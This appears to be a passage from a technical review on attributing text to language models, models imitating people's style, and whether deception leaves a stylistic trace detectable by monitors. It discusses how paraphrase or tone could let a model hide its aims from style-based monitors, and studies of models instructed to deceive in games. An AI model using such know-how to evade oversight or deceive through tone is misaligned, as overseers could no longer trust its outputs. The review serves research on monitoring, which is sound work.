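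Simple instructions about length or formatting did little to hide which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues tested this on only four small models. Their classifier identified the model 96.3% of the time without these instructions, 93.0% when the models were limited to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they were told to use plain text without formatting. Neither instruction asked a model to disguise its style, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model could do that.

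In Sun and colleagues' tests, a classifier identified models well from the original words with their order removed, and about equally well from text reworded to keep the meaning. Each kind of evidence is therefore nearly sufficient without the other, which doesn't quite support the conclusion they draw from the paraphrase and translation results, that meaning matters more than exact word choice. Retraining the classifier on paraphrases also helped, since it can then learn how the paraphrasing model usually rewords phrases GPT-4o uses often. An investigator who had seen only original answers might do worse.

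### What a paraphrase leaves behind

A paraphrase of a model's answer must keep the content, usually keeps the layout and the order of the points, and may keep some of the original words. Any of these could identify the model, so identifying it from a paraphrase does not by itself show that the model is recognisable by its content.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how much layout helps to identify which model wrote an answer. It covered eight newer models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, so guessing would be 12.5% accurate. The classifier was 81.4% accurate on the original answers and 71.9% on full paraphrases. A classifier that used only layout, length, punctuation and repetition fell from 52.4% to 48.1%, so paraphrasing had barely changed these features.

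Modarres and colleagues then cut words from both ends of the paraphrases and removed all formatting, punctuation and capital letters. The full classifier's accuracy dropped to 55.9%, so it kept about 63% of its original advantage over guessing. The clean-up alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points, paraphrasing alone by about 10, and both together by about 26, so the two seem to remove mostly different cues.

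Some of what remained was probably vocabulary that the paraphrasing model had copied. Summaries allow less copying. Sun and colleagues' one-paragraph summaries discarded nearly all of the layout and much of the wording, but the classifier still kept about half of its advantage over guessing.

The most direct evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, whose test stories included some that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. They distinguish a text's prose (its words) from its ideas (what the author decided to say, including claims, events and organisation). Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the prose to a human in all of these mixed stories and the ideas to a model in 98% of them. It also attributed the ideas to a human in every fully human text, so it wasn't simply calling all ideas artificial. Other current models were less reliable, with 72% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for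 Gemini 4 Argon. There seem to have been only about 50 mixed stories.

In one story about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 treated the stock plot and the stated moral as signs that the ideas came from a model. It treated the error "mistook greatness with size" as a sign that a person had written the sentences.

Style and content overlap in these results. According to the models that Desai and colleagues used as detectors, GPT's news articles point out gaps in the evidence, while Gemini's fill them with invented sources and quotations. An invented source usually counts as content, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep it. But inventing sources is also a habit, and it helps identify Gemini just as a favourite word would. If style means a writer's habits, then part of a model's style lies in what it says, and removing that part would change the content of the text.

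### Imitating a particular person

A model might also hide its own style by imitating someone else's. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested how well GPT-4o could imitate private individuals, whose writing is less likely to be in its training data than a famous novelist's. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60.

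Zeng and Nini picked one person's text at random from each collection. GPT-4o rewrote it in the style of other people in the collection, using samples of their writing. Every imitation in a collection started from the same text, so differences in content could not explain why some did better than others. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure with separate planning and drafting stages.

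Six methods of authorship verification then judged whether the imitated person had written the result. Three were statistical methods, for which Zeng and Nini replaced most content words with grammatical labels. The other three were neural networks that place texts by the same author close together. Zeng and Nini converted each method's score into a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same author})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different authors})}$$

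A positive value is evidence that the imitated person wrote the text, a negative value is evidence that someone else did, and a value near zero gives little evidence either way. With base-10 logarithms, a value of −1 would mean that the score is ten times as likely if someone else wrote the text.

The vast majority of the ratios were negative in all three collections. One neural method, STAR, strongly rejected the imitations in every collection, while another, AdHominem, mostly gave values near zero, which are inconclusive. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. More elaborate instructions did not consistently improve GPT-4o's imitations.

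Some methods rejected the imitations more often than they rejected real texts by the wrong person. On the emails, the rejection rate was 69% higher for the neural method LUAR and 40% higher for n-gram tracing, which looks for shared sequences of nine characters. LUAR's increase is less impressive than it sounds because the method had plenty of room to improve. No rejection rate can exceed 100%, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the real emails by the wrong person. The other two statistical methods did slightly worse on imitations than on real texts.

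Zeng and Nini attribute the higher rejection rates partly to lexical diversity. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o repeated itself less than the people it was imitating. Its texts had a higher type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number). They also had higher entropy, meaning their words were less predictable, and compressed less well because they contained fewer repetitions.

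This explanation works well for n-gram tracing, which depends on repeated phrases. It is more speculative for the neural methods, which may have detected signs of machine text in general. Some of the variety could also have come from the texts GPT-4o rewrote, although finding the same pattern in three collections makes this less likely.

The experiment covers only prompting and only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its results may not apply to newer models or to models trained further on a person's writing.

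### Newer models and further training

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person, then tried to write a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. An imitation succeeded if LUAR placed it close enough to the person's real reviews to pass as theirs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time.

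Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Gupta and Ishihara found 690 to 743 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the samples, depending on the instructions, compared with 58 between two halves of the reviewers' own writing. The other models mostly reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did themselves, which fits Zeng and Nini's explanation. The models may be less successful at imitating ordinary writers, because Gupta and Ishihara chose the most consistent reviewers, and most of the models found consistent writers easier to imitate.

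*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) reports much closer imitations. The data came from 81 people who wrote short personal texts such as apologies and thank-you letters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received one text by a person and wrote new ones in the same style. Maier and colleagues also used LUAR, but measured average similarity to another text by the same person.

| Text | Similarity to the person's own writing | Share of the gap closed |
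|---|---|---|
| Draft by o4-mini, an older model, without a sample | 0.498 | 0% |
| The same draft after the person had edited it | 0.546 | 24% |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.643 | 71% |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 0.649 | 75% |
| Another text by the same person | 0.701 | 100% |

The two models came closer to people's own style than the people did when they edited o4-mini's drafts to sound like themselves. It's less clear how much the models were imitating each individual. A letter by any participant might have taught them to write less like o4-mini, and giving them a different participant's letter would have tested this.

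These imitations were still recognisable as machine text. A detector not trained on the same person's writing separated them from human texts with an AUC of 0.95 for Opus and 0.93 for GPT-5.5. Maier and colleagues attribute most of the GPT-5.5 result to length, because length alone gave an AUC of 0.88. But length was almost useless for detecting Opus (0.52), and a detector trained on Opus's texts still detected GPT-5.5's with an AUC of 0.91. The two models therefore probably share stylistic traits largely unrelated to length.

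A model may imitate people better if it already knows their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the account that each comment imitated. It succeeded at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew and could recognise from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither knew nor recognised. Since the same model wrote and judged the comments, it may have been recognising its own exaggerated version of each person's style.

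Further training, or fine-tuning, can change a model's habits more deeply and remove most of its own signature, at least when the model acquires another's. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy at telling the two apart with a classifier fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could distinguish the copies 98.9% of the time.

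Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on human writing also reduces a model's own style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) concludes that it reduces the artificial signature and doesn't merely mask it. Readers with graduate training in creative writing tended to dislike texts that a detector rated as artificial. Stylistic features, mainly clichés, explained 16.4% of this effect before fine-tuning and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier might still detect habits that readers don't mind.

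*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests that detectors may rely partly on style that models pick up in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It reports that this style can be reduced without retraining the model. But post-training can't be the only source of a model's habits, because Sun and colleagues could identify four models 87.3% of the time before that stage, compared with 96.3% after it.

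### Text altered to escape detection

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, examined machine text that existing methods had altered to defeat detectors. Two standard detectors, which score how predictable the words are, averaged AUCs of 0.66 and 0.70 on the altered texts. A detector based on writing style averaged 0.95 and never fell below 0.87.

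The style detector had an advantage because it could compare each text with 100 unaltered examples of machine writing. The examples don't explain the whole difference, because another detector compared the meaning of each text with the same kind of examples and averaged only 0.73. The standard detectors were also weak on unaltered text, scoring between 0.65 and 0.79. The results are therefore better evidence that style survives alteration than that alteration ruins standard detectors.

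Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a stronger system, which rewrites machine text in the style of particular people. None of their detectors, including those based on style, could reliably recognise its output from a single text. The output became easier to detect when they averaged a detector's scores over several texts. Five texts were enough for blog posts, but Reddit comments remained hard to detect in groups of up to about 50.

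Averaging helps because it reduces random variation and leaves any consistent difference intact. In the bell-curve formula for AUC used earlier for probes, averaging over $n$ independent texts multiplies the gap $d$ between machine and human scores by $\sqrt{n}$:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $d=0.2$, one text gives an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, and pooling 50 texts gives 0.84. Pooling works only if the investigator knows that the texts share a source. Someone who mixed their own posts with a model's would weaken the signal.

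### Provenance and aim

Style can give a monitor useful evidence of who or what wrote a text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed the prose of only one in 9,687 human documents to a model. Claude Fable 5.2 named, without a list of candidates, the company behind 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It rarely identified the exact model version, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

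Fable 5.2 identified the right company only 35% of the time for texts from eight other companies' models. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of training models on Claude's outputs, and Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments show how such training could cause this mistake. When a monitor detects Claude's style, the text may therefore be by Claude or by a model that learned from it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sensibly recommends treating attribution from style as probabilistic evidence.

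A text can also come from both a person and a model. Many people have a model polish what they have written, and Fable 5.2 detected the model's contribution to the prose in 81% of such texts. A monitor that treated these texts like fully generated ones would provide little information about who decided what to say.

Knowing for certain which model wrote a text isn't enough to determine the text's aim. The habits that best identify a model appear in nearly everything it writes, so they can't separate its harmful answers from its harmless ones. Authorship may still matter in combination with other facts. For example, a message that claims to come from a colleague but has a model's style may be worth checking, although the colleague may have asked a model to write it. But authorship can't separate the network administrator from the intruder, since Claude would answer both in the same style.

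## Whether deceptive intent leaves a trace in style

Since a model's habits don't reveal its aims, a monitor would need a different trace: a way of writing that appears only when the author is trying to deceive. A monitor that recognised it could catch lies from the wording alone, without knowing the facts or the author. Gröndahl and Asokan call this hypothetical device a "textual lie detector". The argument for it has three premises:

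1. Deceiving changes how people write.
2. The change is the same for every topic and kind of text.
3. A classifier can learn the change from labelled examples.

Stylometry relies on similar assumptions about authors, whose habits partly persist across topics. For a lie detector, the most important assumption is that signs of deception also persist across topics. Researchers can collect and label fake hotel reviews, but a monitor has to judge texts for which nobody has labelled examples, such as a model's account of why it deleted a file.

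### Cues in human writing

Gröndahl and Asokan give two reasons to expect deception to affect how a person writes. Deceivers want to persuade, which may lead them to use more emotional language and more words that express certainty, such as "always". They also often lack first-hand knowledge of what they describe, so they may give less detail and say "I" less often.

Each of these predictions has some support, but the studies in their review often disagree about the direction of a cue:

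| Feature | More common in deceptive text | Less common in deceptive text |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | Fake hotel reviews; emails linked to fraud at Enron | Dating profiles; insincere opinions on abortion and other topics |
| Negative emotion words | Fake negative hotel reviews | Fake positive hotel reviews; dating profiles |
| Words for causes, such as "because" | Answers in a questioning game | Conversations with motivated liars |
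| Specific detail | Fake reviews by experts | Fake reviews by paid crowd workers |

Gröndahl and Asokan count five studies that associate deception with more first-person pronouns and four that associate it with fewer. One of the four, on Enron emails, assumed the cue instead of testing it, but the count also omits the study of dating profiles, which found fewer. Both results make sense, because someone who never stayed at a hotel may write "I" less when they have little to say about the visit, or more to make it sound real. A theory that can explain either result is not much use for predicting what a liar will do on a new topic.

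Ott and colleagues, who compiled the best-known collection of fake hotel reviews, concluded that the emotional words in them come from the impression the reviewer wants to give of the hotel, not from the stress of lying. If so, an honest guest who loved the hotel would use them too. The level of detail depends on how much the deceiver knows, which is why reviews by experts don't fit the usual pattern. Even certainty is an unreliable sign, since in a study of fraudulent financial statements, words of certainty indicated deception among chief financial officers, while words of hesitation indicated it among chief executives.

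Gröndahl and Asokan conclude that there is no evidence of a stylistic trace of deception that stays the same when the content changes. Their review compares published findings without pooling the data, so some of the disagreements could be chance results from small studies. But chance can't easily explain all of them, especially where a cue increases or decreases depending on the deceiver's purpose. Gröndahl and Asokan also suggest that detecting deceptive intent from text alone may be impossible in principle. The conflicting studies don't establish this stronger claim. Cases like the troll's post support it better, because an honest person could have written exactly the same words.

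### Strong results within one domain

The most impressive evidence that software can detect lies in text comes from hotel reviews. Ott and colleagues compared 400 genuine positive reviews from TripAdvisor with 400 fake ones commissioned through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their classifier, which used word pairs and psychological word categories, was 89.8% accurate. Another team reached 91.2% on the same reviews by adding grammatical structure. Untrained people usually do no better than chance at detecting written deception.

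However, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, point out that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor users and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a classifier could do well by telling the two groups apart. Probes trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets had the same problem. About a quarter of the reports the paper covers used these hotel reviews.

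Some of the words that help detect deception are also tied to the subject. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) used language models to turn predictive words into broader patterns that people could understand. These patterns still helped identify fake reviews in new data from the same domain, so they were not accidents of one sample. But "Chicago" would probably not help identify a false dating profile.

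Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers of human deception, covering 97 datasets, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the texts are deceptive. Methods in which people code statements by hand reach about 70%, and newer language models did not improve on simpler classifiers. The literature search ended in March 2025, though, so it did not cover the current generation of models.

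The 74.4% is much higher than one would expect from any single cue. Loconte and colleagues convert a cue's strength into accuracy with

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the difference between deceptive and truthful texts in standard deviations. An earlier analysis of single cues based on word lists found an average $g$ of 0.26, which gives an accuracy of 55.2%. An accuracy of 74.4% requires a $g$ of about 1.31. If cues are independent and equally strong, combining $k$ of them multiplies $g$ by $\sqrt{k}$, so it would take about 25 such cues to reach 74.4%. Real cues overlap, so it would probably take more. A classifier built this way could be quite accurate on familiar texts but fail on a new topic where several of the cues change direction.

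Loconte and colleagues found that testing classifiers on a different dataset reduced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average. This is the best evidence that classifiers learn something that transfers. But researchers had tested only 24% of classifiers this way, and the average combines tests on similar datasets with tests on very different ones. Since 42% of the reports studied fake reviews, the new dataset may often have been another set of reviews. Some classifiers failed completely on a different kind of deception. For example, those that could detect insincere opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans.

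The labels are another weakness. Only 12% of the reports used statements that anyone could verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In many others, researchers asked people to lie and assumed they had done so throughout.

Even if the 74.4% accuracy transferred perfectly, it would be too low for most monitoring. If one text in a hundred were deceptive, a detector that was right 74.4% of the time on both deceptive and honest texts would raise about 34 false alarms for every correct flag.

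In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried to remove differences between honest and deceptive texts that come from how researchers collect them. Each participant saw ten statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump", and chose the one they believed most strongly. They explained why they believed it, then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite, so each person supplied an honest and a deceptive text on the same topic. This produced 484 pairs in German and 402 in English.

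None of the usual cues correlated significantly with deception in these texts, and classifiers performed at about chance on topics outside their training data. In four older English datasets, some cues were statistically significant but weak, and their direction varied between datasets. A standard score for "authentic" language indicated honesty in two collections of opinions but deception in collections of factual claims and personal plans.

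These results count against a general lie detector, but they don't rule out that deception sometimes affects style. In one of the older collections, classifiers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, even on controversial issues absent from their training data. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learned regularities in how the collection was made, but the classifiers may also have learned something about how people defend opinions they don't hold. Arguing that camels store water in their humps is also more like a school debate than lying to an employer. The participants had little at stake and didn't have to invent an experience, so two of the main reasons to expect a trace were missing.

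### False text from honest and dishonest users

A language model might remove whatever trace human lying leaves, because the model chooses the words and the person only decides what to publish. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with Grover and GPT-2 in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Both models are primitive by current standards, so the exact results are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it separates whether a text is false from who or what wrote it.

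For the first dataset, Grover answered questions about CNN articles. The researchers removed the sentence containing the answer from each article before testing. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The true answers represented a responsible user who publishes only correct text, and the false ones a malicious user who publishes only errors. For the second dataset, the researchers reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by deleting some negations and adding the same number elsewhere. They used GPT-2 to find places where a "not" would sound natural.

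They then trained a detector based on Grover for each task:

| What the detector had to distinguish | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| False and true answers, both by Grover | 71 |
| Original articles and articles with 2 changed negations | 53 |
| Original articles and articles with 6 or 10 changed negations | 65 |
| Answers by Grover and answers by people | 83 |
| Human articles and articles with one sentence by GPT-2 | 95 |

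The detector could spot a single machine-written sentence in a long article, but it was much worse at telling whether a machine-written sentence was true. Even its 71% accuracy was inflated by answer length. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length was 56% accurate. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

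A volunteer who was given the same text as the detector scored 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, while another who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. This only suggests that looking things up helped more than studying the style, because there was just one volunteer in each condition.

The negation results are weaker evidence about machine style than they look, because GPT-2 only helped to place the word "not" in text that journalists had written. Some of the labels were also doubtful. Schuster and colleagues checked altered articles that people had mistaken for originals and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them.

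In both datasets, the deceiver is the user. Grover produced its true and false answers under the same instructions, and people sorted them afterwards. If Grover had an aim, it was the same each time, so there was little reason for the style to differ, except that a model may phrase things differently when a question is hard for it.

When a model is trying to deceive, its aim (or the instruction that gave it the aim) can influence every word it produces. That influence could affect style as well as content, so Schuster's results don't rule out a stylistic trace. The human studies don't show that there would be one, because a language model has never stayed at the hotel it reviews, and so a lack of first-hand experience can't separate its lies from its honest answers.

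### Models told to deceive

More recent experiments give the deceptive aim to the model. For *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a player questions two GPT-4.1 agents about an incident such as a security breach. One agent may lie and the other must tell the truth. Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games and picked the deceptive agent in 56.6% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

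The deceptive agent wrote differently from the truthful one. It used a hedge such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers, versus 16.6% for the truthful agent, and asked three times as many questions back. Its answers were slightly shorter, at 71 words versus 75. A classifier that used only hedges, question marks, ellipses and length picked the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time.

This is good evidence that an instruction to deceive can change a model's style. It's less clear that deceiving caused the change, because the deceptive agent was also the guilty one and was given different facts from the truthful agent. A guilty agent that had to be honest might also have hedged. The classifier also had an easier task than a monitor would. It compared two agents, and it was trained and tested on the same three stories, while a monitor usually sees one text and doesn't know the story in advance.

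*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese by 12 models. In the game, a few "wolves" hide among villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. The study compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, leaving out players with special roles because their duties would have affected what they said.

Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, at roughly one extra match with the word list per 1,350 words. The difference in emotional language, which appeared to be the clearest cue, depended almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"), and disappeared without it. One wolf, for example, had called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". This matched the word list for emotion but was an accusation, so the apparent stylistic cue partly reflected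 what the wolves were saying.

Five language models identified wolves from single statements with 60.8% to 70.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They could use content as well as style, so their accuracy doesn't measure a stylistic trace. No one checked whether the statements were lies either, and the speaker's role doesn't settle this, because wolves often tell the truth and villagers make honest mistakes.

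To control for the situation, Cui and colleagues also had six models write a statement for the same point in the same game, either as a villager or as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolves again used more words expressing certainty than the villagers did. But the wolves' role and instructions both differed from the villagers', so this comparison can't isolate the effect of an intention to deceive.

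Hedging increased in both games, so it is the best candidate for a shared cue. But in both, the deceiver was trying to avoid suspicion, and an honest model trying to avoid blame might hedge too. Other cues don't consistently match human studies. In one experiment that Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed, human liars asked more questions, as GPT-4.1 did, but wrote more words, while GPT-4.1 wrote fewer. Neither Candussio nor Cui tested a detector from their game on another kind of text, so these results provide little evidence about transfer across topics.

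Models may also be harder to catch than people. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and guessed which two players were mafia. It found at least one of them in 52.3% of transcripts of GPT-4o players and 58.6% of transcripts of human players. Random guessing would have given 37.8% and 40.3%. The paper describes the difference as consistent across game days, but on the fourth day the models were easier to catch (78% against 62.5%), though that comparison covers only nine games by models and eight by people. The human players also wrote about six words per message and the models about 110, so the transcripts differed in much more than the quality of the deception.

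Monitors can't yet reliably detect deceptive intent by reading a model's activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many lie-detection probes track things that only correlate with truth in their training data, such as compliance with instructions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that detectors should be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, a condition many earlier test models did not meet. It concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

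### Whether a model could hide its intent through style alone

The answer depends on what style reveals and on what the monitor uses. If honest and deceptive texts have the same style, a model has nothing to hide there. Suppose half of all texts are deceptive and a detector sees only a stylistic feature $s$. Its accuracy can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\sum_s\big|P(s\mid\text{deceptive})-P(s\mid\text{honest})\big|$$

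When the feature is equally common in both kinds of text, the sum is zero and no detector can do better than guessing. Even a real difference may not help much. In Candussio's game, a detector that checked a single answer for hedges could be right at most 56.6% of the time, which happens to match the players' score over whole conversations.

Nothing about the style of Alice's true but misleading answer about the cafeteria is suspicious, so she has no need to disguise it. Gröndahl and Asokan recommend comparing a text's content, rather than its style, with that of other texts, for instance by checking a comment against the news article it cites. *DECOR* (2026) develops a similar approach for language models, splitting a response into small units and checking each for ways it distorts the facts. It deliberately tests for distortion instead of intent, because an auditor can identify distortion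 but not intent. A distortion may be an honest mistake, but an operator will often want to know about it anyway.

A monitor that relies on shortcuts is easier to mislead, because rewording can change its verdict while the content stays the same. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase invented personal stories. Of the stories a classifier had confidently labelled as lies, it accepted 35.4% after paraphrasing. The language model had no instruction to mislead. A changed verdict is therefore evidence of a weak monitor, and doesn't by itself show that the writer was hiding something.

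A model could hide its intent from a monitor whose judgment depends on style by changing only its wording, either deliberately or through a habit learned in training. But a person who understood the text, or a monitor that relied on its content, would judge the original and the reworded version the same way.

Tone is the hardest case because it can be part of the message. "The accounts balanced this time" suggests that they usually don't, and cutting "this time" removes that suggestion. Irony can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing a word. If content includes what a reader will reasonably infer, removing the insinuation changes the content, and the model has not hidden its intent through style alone. If content means only the literal claims, a model can pursue an aim entirely through style, and a monitor that checks only those claims will miss it. Hedges raise the same problem,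 since "Perhaps I was running checks" commits the speaker to less than "I was running checks", which a log could disprove.

For example, the model that Smith and colleagues describe wrote about disfavoured loan applicants in more critical language. Its summaries could have been accurate in every detail and still have led a loan officer to reject someone. To test whether the tone mattered, researchers could give some loan officers the original summaries and others the same facts in neutral language. If officers who read the neutral version approved more of the disfavoured applicants, the tone had conveyed something that the facts had not, and a monitor designed to ignore style would have missed it.

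## When content can be separated from style: the mathematical conditions

A monitor built to ignore style would miss the biased tone of those loan summaries only if its developers had counted tone as style. Developers rarely write down what counts as style. They train a model on examples and hope it learns to separate style from content. Researchers have studied the mathematical conditions under which training data can determine this split, and these depend heavily on how the examples are paired.

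The usual starting point is that each text $x$ comes from hidden content $c$ and hidden style $s$, both lists of numbers, through an unknown function $f$:

$$x=f(c,s)$$

The developer sees only $x$ and wants to learn an encoder $g$, a function that turns a text into a representation, so that $g(x)$ keeps all of $c$ and nothing of $s$.

### Why a pile of texts does not settle the split

Suppose $c$ measures how much a message asks for and $s$ measures how blunt it is. Both vary independently and follow a standard bell curve. Now define two other variables:

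$$u=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. Since $c$ and $s$ can be calculated from $u$ and $v$, a second function produces the same texts, with the same frequencies, from $u$ and $v$. So one researcher could say that the content is $c$, and another that it is $u$, which might be called pushiness, and no number of texts would show which was right.

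But the two researchers disagree about particular messages. A message with $c=1$ and $s=1$ has $u\approx1.41$. If a rewrite changes only the bluntness, to $s=-1$, then $c$ stays at 1 but $u$ drops to 0. The first researcher would call this a change of style, and the second a change of content.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the problem is general. For any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets that have the same distribution and in which every new variable depends on every old one. An encoder that separates one set must therefore mix up another that fits the data equally well. The theorem also covers distributions that, unlike the bell curve in the example, look different after a rotation.

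They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate hidden variables without labels. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without labels.

The theorem leaves room for separation to succeed in some cases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that a model's built-in assumptions may happen to produce the right split. The split then depends on those assumptions as well as the data, and a developer would need some reason to trust them.

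### What pairs of texts add

The two researchers could settle their argument by comparing pairs of messages that differ only in style and checking whether $c$ or $u$ is equal in both. If bluntness changes from $s$ to $\tilde s$, $c$ stays the same while $u$ changes by $(\tilde s-s)/\sqrt2$.

The main theorem of this kind comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They had images in mind, where the second member of a pair is usually a cropped or recoloured copy of the first. Each pair consists of $x=f(c,s)$ and $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. The theorem assumes that:

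1. The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so each observation corresponds to exactly one combination of content and style.
2. The hidden variables are continuous, and their density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
3. Every style variable has some chance of changing between the two members of a pair. When it changes, it can take any value close to the original one.

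Content and style don't have to be independent. Content may influence style, as when people write more formally about funerals than about football. Only some of the style variables have to change in any pair.

The encoder outputs as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables, so the developer has to know how many there are. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big]-H(g(x))$$

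The first term penalises different outputs for the two members of a pair. An encoder that gave every text the same output would minimise this term. The second term, the entropy $H$, prevents this by rewarding outputs that spread evenly over the available space. Training a guard model to score paraphrases alike, as Pinneri and Louizos did, resembles using the first term without the second.

According to the theorem, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Its output therefore contains all the information about content and nothing else. But the theorem doesn't separate the parts of content from each other. $h$ can be any invertible function, so if the content consists of a topic and a request, each output number may mix the two.

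### Why the proof works, and a weak step

The proof first shows that the minimum is zero. An encoder can reach it by extracting $c$ and stretching its values until they are uniformly distributed. Any encoder that reaches the minimum must therefore give both members of a pair the same output, with probability one, and distribute its outputs uniformly.

Suppose such an encoder's output depended on a style variable such as bluntness. Because the functions are smooth, there would be a small range in which increasing bluntness either always raised or always lowered some output number. By the third assumption, some pairs would have one message near the bottom of that range and the other near the top. Their outputs would differ, but the two messages in a pair must have equal outputs. So the output can't depend on bluntness or, by the same argument, on any other style variable.

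The proof must also show that no content is lost. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that a smooth function that spreads content evenly over a space of the same dimension must be invertible. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a closely related objective in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, but the current version of their paper claims only that the function is locally invertible. Such a function gives different outputs for similar contents but may give the same output for two very different ones. Similarly, if a long strip of paper is bent into a ring until its ends overlap, neighbouring points stay apart but two distant points can end up in the same place.

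In principle, this would be a serious failure for a monitor, because a harmful request and an unrelated harmless one could share a representation. It is unclear how often this would happen in a trained model. The argument that the representation excludes style doesn't depend on this step.

### The experiment

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data, where they knew the true content and style. They generated five content and five style variables, mixed them with a random neural network, and trained a five-output encoder on pairs of examples. To approximate the objective above, they used contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar outputs for members of a pair and different outputs for unrelated examples. They then used regression to predict the content and style variables from the encoder's output. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation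 in these variables that the regression explained.

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence between hidden variables | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Also of style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered content almost perfectly every time. Most of the 0.80 for style probably reflects style's dependence on content, which makes style partly predictable even from a representation that contains no separate information about it. The 0.37 is more of a problem. When content variables are correlated, the encoder needs fewer than five outputs to represent them, and it uses the spare room for style. The theorem rules this out at the exact minimum, but training only gets close to that minimum.

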